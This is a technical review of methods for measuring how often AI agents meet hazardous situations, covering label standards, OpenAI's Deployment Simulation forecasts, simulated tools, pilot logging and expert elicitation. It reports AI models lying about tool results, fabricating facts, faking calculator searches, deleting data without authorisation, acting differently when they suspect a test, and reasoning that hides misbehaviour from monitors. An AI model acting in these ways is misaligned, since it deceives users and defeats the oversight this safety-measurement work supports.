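| Controlling devices | 113 | 89 | 37 |
| Planning and scheduling | 96 | 44 | 18 |
| Web browsing | 96 | 62 | 60 |
| Financial operations | 71 | 47 | 46 |

So no single factor converts strict counts into lenient ones. A developer who calculated a factor from a pilot of mostly web browsing would badly misjudge an agent that customers used to control devices.

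These percentages are a poor guide to how common ambiguity is in ordinary use, because Luo and colleagues deliberately kept ambiguous records when selecting the final set. But they show that a classifier can favour one standard without instructions to do so. Given the same instructions for both standards, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched 68% of the strict labels and 83% of the lenient ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83% of the strict labels and 74% of the lenient ones. If a prompt uses the word "unsafe" without specifying a standard, it leaves that choice to the model.

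### Judging single steps

Several teams have moved from labelling whole sessions to labelling each step, since a monitor has to judge a call before it runs. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces TS-Bench, a test in which a model sees the user's request, the history so far and the next planned call. Each call is labelled safe (0), controversial (0.5) or unsafe (1). *ToolSafe* reports results both with controversial calls counted as unsafe and with them counted as safe.

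The share of calls that count as unsafe depends substantially on how controversial calls are treated. In the part of the test drawn from AgentHarm, 210 of 731 calls are unsafe and 315 are controversial. The unsafe share is 28.7% if controversial calls count as safe, 50.3% if each counts as half, and 71.8% if they count as unsafe. In the part drawn from Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated attacks, the corresponding shares of the 5,237 calls are 20.5%, 34.4% and 48.4%.

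The middle label also means different things in the two parts. In the AgentHarm records, it covers any call made during a malicious request unless the call uses an explicitly harmful tool, so a simple search can score 0.5. In the other part, it covers calls to attack tools that don't cause severe damage. The researchers excluded calls from a third set, drawn from AgentDojo, if they served an attacker's goal but changed nothing, because their effects were ambiguous. Each choice is reasonable for training a monitor, but an average score would not measure the same thing in all three sets.

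Step labels are most useful for harm that builds up. In *StepSafe* (2026), a language model reads each session in full and, if the session is unsafe, marks three of the agent's actions: the first visible sign of danger, the boundary at which a monitor should stop the agent, and the last action at which stopping it could still prevent the harm. The monitor should let the agent continue before the first sign and ask the user between that sign and the boundary.

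Suppose the first sign comes at step 12, the boundary at step 18 and the last chance at step 20. Someone counting hazardous steps could report 1 (only the boundary), 3 (from the boundary to the last chance) or 9 (from the first sign to the last chance). The session count is 1 in every case. A developer can store the step numbers for designing safeguards and still compare sources by session count.

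### Yes-or-no labels and graded scores

A binary (yes-or-no) label is easy to count, and the formulas for prevalence and importance weights require one. Luo and colleagues chose binary labels for clarity and because most other tests use them, but they acknowledge that such labels can't show how serious a risk was or how confident the labeller felt. A binary label also gives a misdirected email the same weight as a destroyed database.

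A graded score keeps more of that information and lets a developer decide later where to draw the line, but the scale can shift between sources. Suppose a team scores 1,000 calls from 0 to 3, giving 6 calls a score of 3, 9 a score of 2, and 30 a score of 1. If a call counts as hazardous from 2 upwards, the rate is 1.5%. Another team sets a slightly lower bar for "moderate" and gives 10 of those 30 calls a 2 instead of a 1, so its rate is 2.5% for the same calls. Scores from 1 to 10, like those in Anthropic's study of tool calls, leave even more room for such shifts unless each number has a definition.

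People also find grades harder to assign. Mou and colleagues labelled one large set of calls by a majority vote of three language models because people found it so difficult to separate "potentially unsafe" from "unsafe". Their monitor, TS-Guard, matched the labels on the Agent Security Bench calls 95% of the time when it only had to separate safe calls from the rest, but 87% when it had to give the exact grade.

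These disagreements seem to be more about what happened or what the rule was than about small differences in calibration. *AgentBoundary* (2026) scores the risk of tool calls from 0 to 3. It reports how often two people's scores were identical and how often they were no more than one point apart, on the ground that neighbouring scores often reflect only a different sense of severity. The risk scores were identical 91.5% of the time and within one point 91.7% of the time, so people who disagreed about risk nearly always did so by two points or more.

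A single score causes trouble partly because it mixes several questions. The grading instructions in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* use one score for how far the agent went beyond what the user authorised and another for how serious and reversible the unauthorised part was. An agent that permanently deletes one extra file and an agent that reorganises a whole project in an easily reversible way might both get a middling score on a single scale, but here they get different pairs of scores.

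For hazard counts, the developer can replace most grades with facts that labellers can check: whether the user had authority over the data, whether a backup existed, how much was beyond recovery, and what stopped the command. A written rule then turns these facts into "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". If the developer later decides that deletions with a full backup should no longer count, a program can apply the new rule to every stored record from the pilot and the telemetry, without anyone rereading the sessions. Graded scores are still useful for deciding which calls a person should look at first, because a shift in the scale does little damage there.

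## Using one classifier on simulations and live traffic

Clear definitions and rules for borderline cases make counts comparable only if one classifier applies them to every source. The best-documented example of this approach is Deployment Simulation, the OpenAI replay method described earlier. Developers can copy most of its design to count hazardous situations instead of misbehaviour.

### How Deployment Simulation works

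The new model continues real conversations that users had with the current one. Williams and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent traffic. The conversation up to and including each message is the opening, which may contain several earlier exchanges.

The model writes one reply to each opening, in an environment as close to the live product as the researchers can make it. The method therefore can't show how the user would have reacted or what the model would have done next. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

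Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any that seem worth tracking, then freeze a grading prompt for each category. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the conversation but labels only the last reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same grader and prompts on the new model's real replies.

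For a new model $X$ and an old model $Y$, the forecast for category $c$ is $r_c(X \to Y)$, the share of $X$'s replies in that category when it continues conversations from $Y$. This forecast can be compared with $r_c(X)$, the share of $X$'s replies in that category in real use.

The main study covers four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations. Of its 20 categories, 11 concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to be working in the background. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents, users who had not agreed to this use of their data, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining traffic, and comparing them with unfiltered traffic would be unfair even with identical graders.

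### What has to stay frozen

The developer has to freeze the prompt, the grader model, the grader's effort setting and the material it receives. A forecast also depends on the simulation software. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it continue GPT-5.4's conversations and estimated how often it would produce disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company could not fairly check those estimates against GPT-5.5's real traffic because it had changed the simulation pipeline so much since making them. A developer should therefore keep a working copy of the whole pipeline.

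A frozen prompt can also be consistently wrong. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI traced one poor evaluation score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, which its policies permit. A frozen prompt that counted these translations as violations would make the same mistake on simulated and live replies. The forecast might then closely match the measured live rate even though both were too high.

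The date of the freeze matters too. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team therefore finished the published forecasts after launch, but without seeing the live results.

### Why the method does not count situations

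In the formula used earlier for the rate of hazardous actions, $\pi_s$ is how often situation $s$ arises and $a_s$ is how often the agent acts badly in it. Deployment Simulation takes the situations from the old model's conversations and the behaviour from the new model, so its forecast is roughly

$$r(X \to Y) = \sum_s \pi_s^{\text{old}}\, a_s^{\text{new}}$$

The method gives the overall rate of bad actions without separating how often the situation arises from how often the agent then acts badly. A forecast of 0.01% could mean that a situation arises in 0.4% of sessions and the agent acts badly in 2.5% of those, or that it arises in 0.1% and the agent acts badly in 10% of those. A developer who needs importance weights has to know which of these is true.

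The forecast also assumes that the new version will encounter the same mix of situations as the old one. Suppose the first pair of figures is right, but the new version launches with broader permissions and the situation becomes twice as common. The real rate will be 0.02%, twice the forecast, even though the simulation measured the new agent's behaviour accurately. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after such a sudden change in what a model can do.

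To count situations, the developer needs a second classifier that applies the situation codebook to the same sessions. For the cloud agent, it would flag sessions in which the agent could have deleted data without authority, regardless of what it then did. The developer should run the classifier on the opening alone, then on the opening plus the new agent's steps. The first run counts the situations that already existed, and subtracting that count from the second gives the number that the new agent got itself into.

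But the classifier can't correct for an unrepresentative set of sessions. The cloud agent's simulator produced the hazard in 90 of 1,500 episodes, or 6%. Suppose the developer reruns the frozen prompt on all 1,500 and it flags 88. The rate is still about 6%, because the designers wrote the hazard into so many scenarios. If the developer instead replays 1,500 openings chosen at random from real sessions, the same prompt might flag five, or 0.33%. That is close to the pilot's figure, though with only five cases the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 0.8%.

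### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used challenging prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each category's rate would match the previous model's.

Challenging prompts existed for nine categories of disallowed content. Over three successive releases, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, including all 7 that the challenging prompts predicted correctly. Three of the five cases that only the simulation predicted correctly concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts could only predict no change. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts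 in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself, because any error shared by the two simulated rates cancels out when they are compared. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but the direction was right. For this reason, OpenAI reported its forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol as changes between two simulations.

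The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. A correlation this high doesn't require accurate forecasts. Forecasts that were always half the true rate would have a correlation of 1, and some categories are over 100 times as common as others, so knowing which ones are common is enough to produce a high correlation. For the 20 published GPT-5.4 rates, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates have one of about 0.87.

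The following rates, all per 100,000 replies, show where the simulation helped and where it didn't:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But for harassment and fabricated facts, GPT-5.2's rate was a much better predictor of GPT-5.4's rate than the simulation was.

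Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming unchanged rates. The researchers scored each forecast $p$ by how surprising it made the real result, $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher (p = 0.66). The scoring rule gives most weight to common categories, so a few of them largely decided the result. The simulation's worse score on fabricated facts roughly cancelled out its better score on lying about tools, and its worse score on calculator hacking left it with the higher average.

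A copying mistake at first made the simulation look better by making the old rate seem a poor forecast. The registered analysis gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

The simulation was most useful for categories whose rates changed substantially. It was closer to the real rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other nine. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, but can combine the two methods by multiplying the old live rate by the factor by which the simulated rate changed. For hate, that gives 17.9 × 25.1 / 14.3, or about 31, which is closer to the real 39.0 than either the old rate or the simulation's own forecast. Across the nine disallowed-content categories, this would have reduced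 the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.2. This calculation was made after the fact on very few categories, so the combined method is worth testing on later releases before anyone relies on it.

### The 21-fold miss on calculator hacking

The researchers measured most errors by how many times too high or too low a forecast was. For a forecast $r_1$ and a real rate $r_2$, the multiplicative error is

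$$\max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

A perfect forecast has an error of 1, and a forecast of half or double the real rate has an error of 2. For calculator hacking, the fake searches described earlier, the error is 35.2 / 1.7, or about 21. In a million replies, the developer would have expected 17 cases and found 352.

Subtracting one rate from the other would give a different impression than the ratio does. The forecast for fabricated facts was too low by 195.1 per 100,000, compared with 33.5 for calculator hacking, even though the fabricated facts forecast was off by a factor of only 2.5. For rare and serious hazards, the ratio is usually more informative. For example, a developer who expects one destroyed database a year and gets 21 has a serious problem, even if both rates are tiny.

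The ratio is unusable when either count is zero, so the researchers replaced $K/N$ with $(K + \tfrac{1}{2})/(N + 1)$. If a simulation of 200,000 replies has no cases, its rate becomes about 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. A real rate of 1 per 100,000 then gives an error of 4 instead of infinity.

To find the cause of an error, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued openings from its own real conversations. This splits the forecast's error into two parts:

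$$\frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X)} = \frac{r_c(X \to Y)}{r_c(X \to X)} \times \frac{r_c(X \to X)}{r_c(X)}$$

The first ratio compares old openings with new ones in the same simulated environment, so it shows the effect of the mix of conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies by the same model to the same kind of openings, so it shows the effect of the environment. If the old openings double the rate and the simulated environment halves it, the two effects cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

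The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold miss. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. When OpenAI later had GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations, the median error from the environment was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Several of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance.

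This analysis suggests that GPT-5.4 rarely hacked the calculator in the simulation. If so, a better grading prompt would not have prevented the miss. But if different graders had scored the simulated and live replies, the second ratio would have reflected differences between the graders as well as between the environments.

The other part of the error comes from the mix of conversations, and it shrinks if the openings are recent. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period but later concluded that recent traffic might have been better, because rates also vary within a single model's deployment.

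### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls in its next turn, and its actions depend on what the tools return. Williams and colleagues replaced the live tools with a second language model and tested this substitute on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

The model simulating the tools had four kinds of help. It could see the original session, so it could give the same answer if the new agent made the same call, though this helped less once the new agent took a different path. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run harmless commands on it. It could also look up how tools had responded in other sessions, and it had read-only access to network services.

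To test realism, another model, the discriminator, received the opening of a session and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the extra help, the discriminator picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

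Even at a win rate of 49.5%, simulations can contain errors that distort the hazard count. Suppose the discriminator always recognises a flawed simulation and otherwise guesses. If a share $d$ of simulations are flawed, the simulated continuation wins $(1-d)/2$ of the time. A win rate of 11.6% then implies that 77% are flawed, and 49.5% implies that 1% are. But the cloud agent's hazard arises in only about 0.3% of sessions, so the flawed 1% could include every hazardous one. For example, the model simulating the tools might list only the user's own folders and omit the one that belonged to another team. The classifier would correctly answer "no", and the hazard would not be counted.

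A discriminator may also miss flaws that matter, so it helps to compare rates of misaligned behaviour directly. OpenAI found that when GPT-5.4 continued its own coding sessions with simulated tools, these rates were just about within the error bars of the real ones. The simulations' win rate against the discriminator was lower for later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI had also switched to GPT-5.6 Sol as the discriminator, so the simulations may not have become less realistic.

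OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example of this method. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue the same 54,218 internal coding tasks and ran the same monitor on both to count actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). Both models started from the same point in each task, so differences in the work they were given can't explain the gap.

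The models might have behaved differently because they suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original traffic. Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI counted only the tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs.

The monitor is harder to rule out as a cause. It relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports in the same system card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The monitor may therefore miss a larger share of Astra's hazardous actions, so its sensitivity can differ between models even with the same prompt.

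### Public conversations and hidden reasoning

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the rate in each category with the rate in recent live traffic.

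The old chats were surprisingly informative. In 95% of cases, the WildChat rate was within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, while the rates ranged over a factor of 10,000. For the three models in the main study, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues used recent private conversations. WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

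It did much worse in six categories closely related to agents' work: misrepresenting completed work, promising background work, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others.

The 37-fold figure doesn't fit with the average error of 3.6 that the researchers also report across all eight categories of misalignment, six of which are on this list. A multiplicative error can't be below 1, so if those six categories had errors 37 times larger than the other two, the average would be at least 28. The researchers must have calculated the two figures differently, perhaps with and without the adjustment for zero counts. The six categories also did significantly worse on a score that allows for sampling noise, so the gap is real even if its size is unclear.

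The likely reason is that WildChat contains few of the relevant situations. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and some consist only of a greeting. A model has few chances to lie about a tool in a conversation that gives it no reason to use one. The live traffic in this comparison came from ChatGPT rather than coding agents, so public chats could be an even poorer guide to an agent that manages servers.

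Some categories depend on a model's full reasoning, which outside researchers usually can't see. A false claim counts as fabricated, for example, only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was false. Without the reasoning, the grader can't distinguish a fabrication from a mistake.

Sheahan and Carroll regraded the WildChat replies without showing the grader the reasoning. The average error for misalignment rose from 3.6 to 4.0. In the main study, which used fewer models, it rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was much larger for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

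A classifier can label the same situation differently when it has less information, even if its prompt is unchanged. If the cloud agent's simulations store its reasoning but its telemetry does not, the developer should hide the simulated reasoning from the classifier when comparing the two. This would have little effect on the entry for unauthorised deletion, which relies on permissions and ownership records. If the telemetry lacked the permissions, however, many answers would change to "cannot tell".

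### Testing for missing categories

A fixed list of categories leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues therefore searched GPT-5.4's real replies after release for misaligned behaviour that did not fit any existing category. They had worked out beforehand how common such behaviour would have to be for the search to find it.

They assumed that the audit would always notice a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample contained at least $m = 10$ cases of it. They also assumed that there were at most $M = 10$ new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. Each kind could then have a chance of at most 0.05 / 10, or 0.5%, of appearing fewer than ten times. The detection threshold $\theta^*$ is the lowest rate that meets this condition:

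$$\Pr[\text{Binomial}(N, \theta^*) < m] \le \frac{0.05}{M}$$

Here $N$ is the number of replies in the sample, about 700,000. A behaviour with an expected count of 20 will appear fewer than ten times in about 0.5% of samples. The threshold is therefore 20 / 700,000, or about 0.003%.

The audit found no unlisted kind of misbehaviour. If the assumptions hold, any unlisted kind occurred in at most about 3 out of 100,000 replies. In a product that gives a million replies a day, one could still occur 28 times a day within that limit.

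The assumption that the audit always detects ten cases among 700,000 replies is strong. The main evidence for it is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common. If the audit detects only half of all cases and must detect ten, the threshold doubles to about 0.006%. The test also provides no evidence about the traffic the researchers left out, including coding agents.

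Searching simulated replies before release can reveal new behaviour even when the conversation openings are old, because the openings only have to give the new model an occasion to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll found that GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often on WildChat as it had in real use, although the models in the original chats had not behaved that way. The search will still miss very rare behaviour. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

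The threshold is much higher for a small pilot. Under the same assumptions, the cloud agent's 4,000 sessions give a threshold of 20 / 4,000, or 0.5%. Unauthorised deletion was possible in only 0.3% of sessions, so the audit could easily miss another hazard just as common. To lower the threshold to one session in 10,000, the developer would need about 200,000 sessions. If a more careful search let reviewers recognise a new hazard from three cases instead of ten, the required expected count would fall to about 9.3 and the pilot's threshold to 0.23%.

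## Putting pilots and expert estimates on the same definitions

A frozen classifier can label pilot sessions only if the pilot's logs contain the facts its prompt requires. Expert estimates are harder to standardize because nobody can relabel them afterwards, so the question given to the experts has to include the definition.

### What a pilot has to log

Whether a deletion counts as unauthorised under the codebook depends on the agent's permissions, which data were involved, and who may delete them. Many logs record only the data involved. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, found that logging systems commonly keep the inputs and results of an agent's operations, but fewer keep permissions. Software can copy a command and its output as they pass, but it has to look up permissions separately and match them to the right action.

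A log can also record a call in too little detail to be much use. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a database call logged without its arguments or the returned data, which shows only that a call took place. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

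If 200 of the cloud agent's 4,000 pilot sessions had no ownership records and were all labeled "cannot tell", the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.3% to 5.3%. Leaving those sessions out would be risky, because folders without an owner tag may be the ones people disagree about.

For the cloud agent, the pilot should store the following:

| Record | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Full tool arguments and replies | Which data came up |
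| Permissions in force at each step | Whether the agent could delete the data |
| Owner tags and access lists, copied at the time | Who could authorise the deletion, even if the tags later change |
| Blocked and failed attempts, with the cause | Whether missing permissions or a separate check stopped the command |
| The user's instructions and approvals | What the user authorised |
| The state of the data afterwards | Whether any harm followed |

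*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends logging most of these. Blocked attempts are easy to overlook. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, then the agent rewrites it and a person approves the second version. A log that contains only the sent email would miss the first attempt. An empty "blocked" field may mean either that nothing was blocked or that the software doesn't record blocks. Before the pilot, a developer can check whether the software records them by provoking a blocked deletion in a test account and looking for it in the log.

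Privacy is a reason to log less. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging hashes of a call's parameters and outputs. A hash is a short code computed from the data, which can later confirm that a particular command ran without revealing its text. But a classifier can't read a folder's name or owner from a hash. The developer could extract those facts before hashing, but categories defined later may need facts that weren't extracted. A better compromise for a pilot is to ask participants to agree to full logging, restrict who can read the logs, and set a date for deleting them.

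The same field name can mean different things in two logs. In the pilot, "approved" might mean that a person clicked a button, while in the telemetry it might also cover commands that a standing rule allowed.

### Separating definitions from real differences

With complete logs, the developer can measure the effect of a change in definition by labelling the same sessions under each definition. If the pilot team had counted only attempted deletions, it might have flagged 3 of the 4,000 sessions, while 12 meet the codebook's definition. Because the sessions are the same, this fourfold difference comes entirely from the definition. The developer then applies the codebook to both the pilot and the telemetry. Any remaining difference is due to chance, classifier errors or real differences in how people use the agent.

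Differences in users and tasks can be checked by reweighting the pilot. Suppose 1,000 pilot sessions used storage shared between teams and 9 of them were hazardous, while 3,000 used separate storage and 3 were hazardous. The rates are 0.9% and 0.1%. If customers use shared storage in 40% of their sessions, the pilot predicts a customer rate of

$$0.4 \times 0.9\% + 0.6 \times 0.1\% = 0.42\%$$

The telemetry gave a rate of 0.40% once converted to sessions, so the kind of storage could explain the whole difference from the pilot's 0.30%. Chance could also explain it. With only nine cases, the rate for shared storage could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.7%. The calculation is still useful because a developer who knows before launch that customers share storage more often can correct the forecast.

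Supervision is harder to adjust for. A staff member who approves every step may stop the agent before it lists another team's folder, so the hazardous situation never arises. Randomly assigning participants either to approve each step or to let the agent run freely would detect only a very large effect, because at a rate of 0.3%, two groups of 2,000 sessions would have about six cases each. The developer could more realistically log how each session was supervised and, once there is more data, compare sessions supervised the same way.

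### Why incident reports give a different count

Some pilots rely on staff to report problems, which takes less work than reading every session. But staff report only what they notice and think worth reporting. If the agent lists another team's folder, leaves it alone and finishes the job, the user has nothing to report, even though the session counts as hazardous under the codebook.

In hospitals, voluntary reports pick up about 4% of the adverse events found by trigger-based review, according to a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*. In trigger-based review, reviewers search patients' records for clues, such as an abnormal laboratory result, then read the flagged records to see whether harm occurred. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* gives a smaller gap for harm from medication,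 where other methods detect up to eight times as many events as voluntary reports.

A developer can't simply multiply the number of reports by 8 or 25, because reports also capture a different mix of events. According to the medication review, reports mainly pick out events with minor harm and errors that could have led to harm, and miss more serious types. A review of records isn't a neutral standard either. *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* found a higher prevalence with a 53-trigger tool than with an 18-trigger one.

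Suppose staff in the cloud agent's pilot file eight incident reports. Two concern sessions among the 12 that the classifier flagged. Five are about other problems, such as a server that the agent shut down, and one describes an unauthorised deletion that the classifier missed. The two lists have only two sessions in common, even though their totals of 8 and 12 are fairly close. The report of the missed deletion is the most useful of the eight because it exposes an error in the classifier. Each report needs a session identifier to make such checks possible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also recommends that developers be ready to give investigators fuller logs than the incident report contains.

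### What experts think they are estimating

Suppose a developer asks five engineers how often the cloud agent will face a "dangerous deletion". One may think of data that nobody can restore, and another of any deletion without the user's confirmation. These two could answer "one task in 2,000" and "one task in 50" even if they agree completely about what the agent will do. The average of their answers would not estimate how often either kind of deletion happens.

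Researchers call this linguistic uncertainty, and it is an old problem in risk assessment. Carey and Burgman (2008) wrote a paper on how to minimise it. *Expert Judgements in Risk Analysis*, on safety in university laboratories, describes how it leads experts to different results and makes the risks impossible to compare. In an elicitation about the health risks of two flame retardants, the experts had different ideas of what counted as a "policy action", which *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* acknowledges could have influenced their answers.

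Probability words such as "likely" cause similar trouble. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people agreed more about what an assessment meant when it gave numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when it gave the words alone. But a range such as "between 0.1% and 1% of tasks" is still ambiguous if the experts haven't defined the event they are counting.

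### The clarity test

Decision analysts check that a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. The question passes this "clarity test" if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets much the same standard for its assessors, requiring that the true answer to a question could be determined, at least in principle.

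"How often will the agent face a dangerous deletion?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether the agent must actually delete something, whether a backup makes the deletion safe, and whose sessions count. A question can pass the test and still be hard to answer or useless. For example, "How many commands will contain the letter q?" passes but isn't useful.

Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from AI may differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks over five years. They defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of such an outcome if no further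 precautions are taken. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The forecasters were also different people, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and that a $100 billion loss may not be equivalent to a million deaths. The paper also gives the next level down, "severe", an upper limit of $10 billion, so a clairvoyant would have to ask how to classify a loss of $50 billion, which appears to fit neither level.

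Narrower questions are easier to define. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked how likely a criminal group is to complete one step of a cyberattack, developing and deploying malware, given the hardest test task its AI model can solve. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) split attacks into defined steps and had nine experts estimate the parts of one attack scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no such limit. A count per 10,000 sessions is also limited, but experts' estimates for a rare event can still differ a hundredfold.

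### A procedure for asking experts

Both cyber studies used the IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) protocol. Experts study the question and make private estimates, discuss the reasons for their differences, and then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

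A developer could adapt it for the cloud agent as follows:

1. Give at least five experts the codebook entry, the labelled examples, and a description of the agent's tools, permissions and expected customers.
2. Have each expert classify about 20 new test cases alone. Go through the mistakes and repeat with fresh cases, until the experts apply the entry as trained labellers do.
3. Ask for the lowest plausible number of hazardous sessions per 10,000, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is that the true number lies in the range.
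4. Show everyone the anonymous estimates and reasons, and have the group discuss what each person counted.
5. Ask the same questions again in private and average the answers.

The second step, an addition to the protocol, resembles a practice in *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*. Experts saw draft species groupings before making estimates, and their comments often led to revisions. A developer who wants such comments should collect them before freezing the codebook. The experts also need to know that the test cases aren't a representative sample. If half the cases are hazardous, they may conclude that the hazard is common.

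Experts choose their own level of confidence in the third step, so their ranges need converting to a common level before anyone compares them. If an expert gives a best estimate $b$, a lower limit $l$ and a confidence of $c$, the lower limit of an 80% range is

$$l_{80} = b - (b - l)\,\frac{0.8}{c}$$

and the upper limit works the same way. Someone who answers 10, 60 and 25 with 60% confidence gets a range of 5 to about 72.

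The discussion matters most when one expert has misread the question. Suppose the experts' initial best estimates are 10, 25, 30, 60 and 500, which average 125. During the discussion, the fifth expert finds that they had counted every deletion made without confirmation, and lowers their estimate to 50. If the others keep theirs, the average falls to 35.

### Whether the protocol improves accuracy

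The best evidence comes from ecology, where researchers could check predictions against later measurements. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Of the 58 who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per survey tow and corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

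Groups improved less. Six of the eight became more accurate, but only slightly. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a difference of one question out of 13. There was no control group, so simply asking people to think again might have helped as much as the discussion did.

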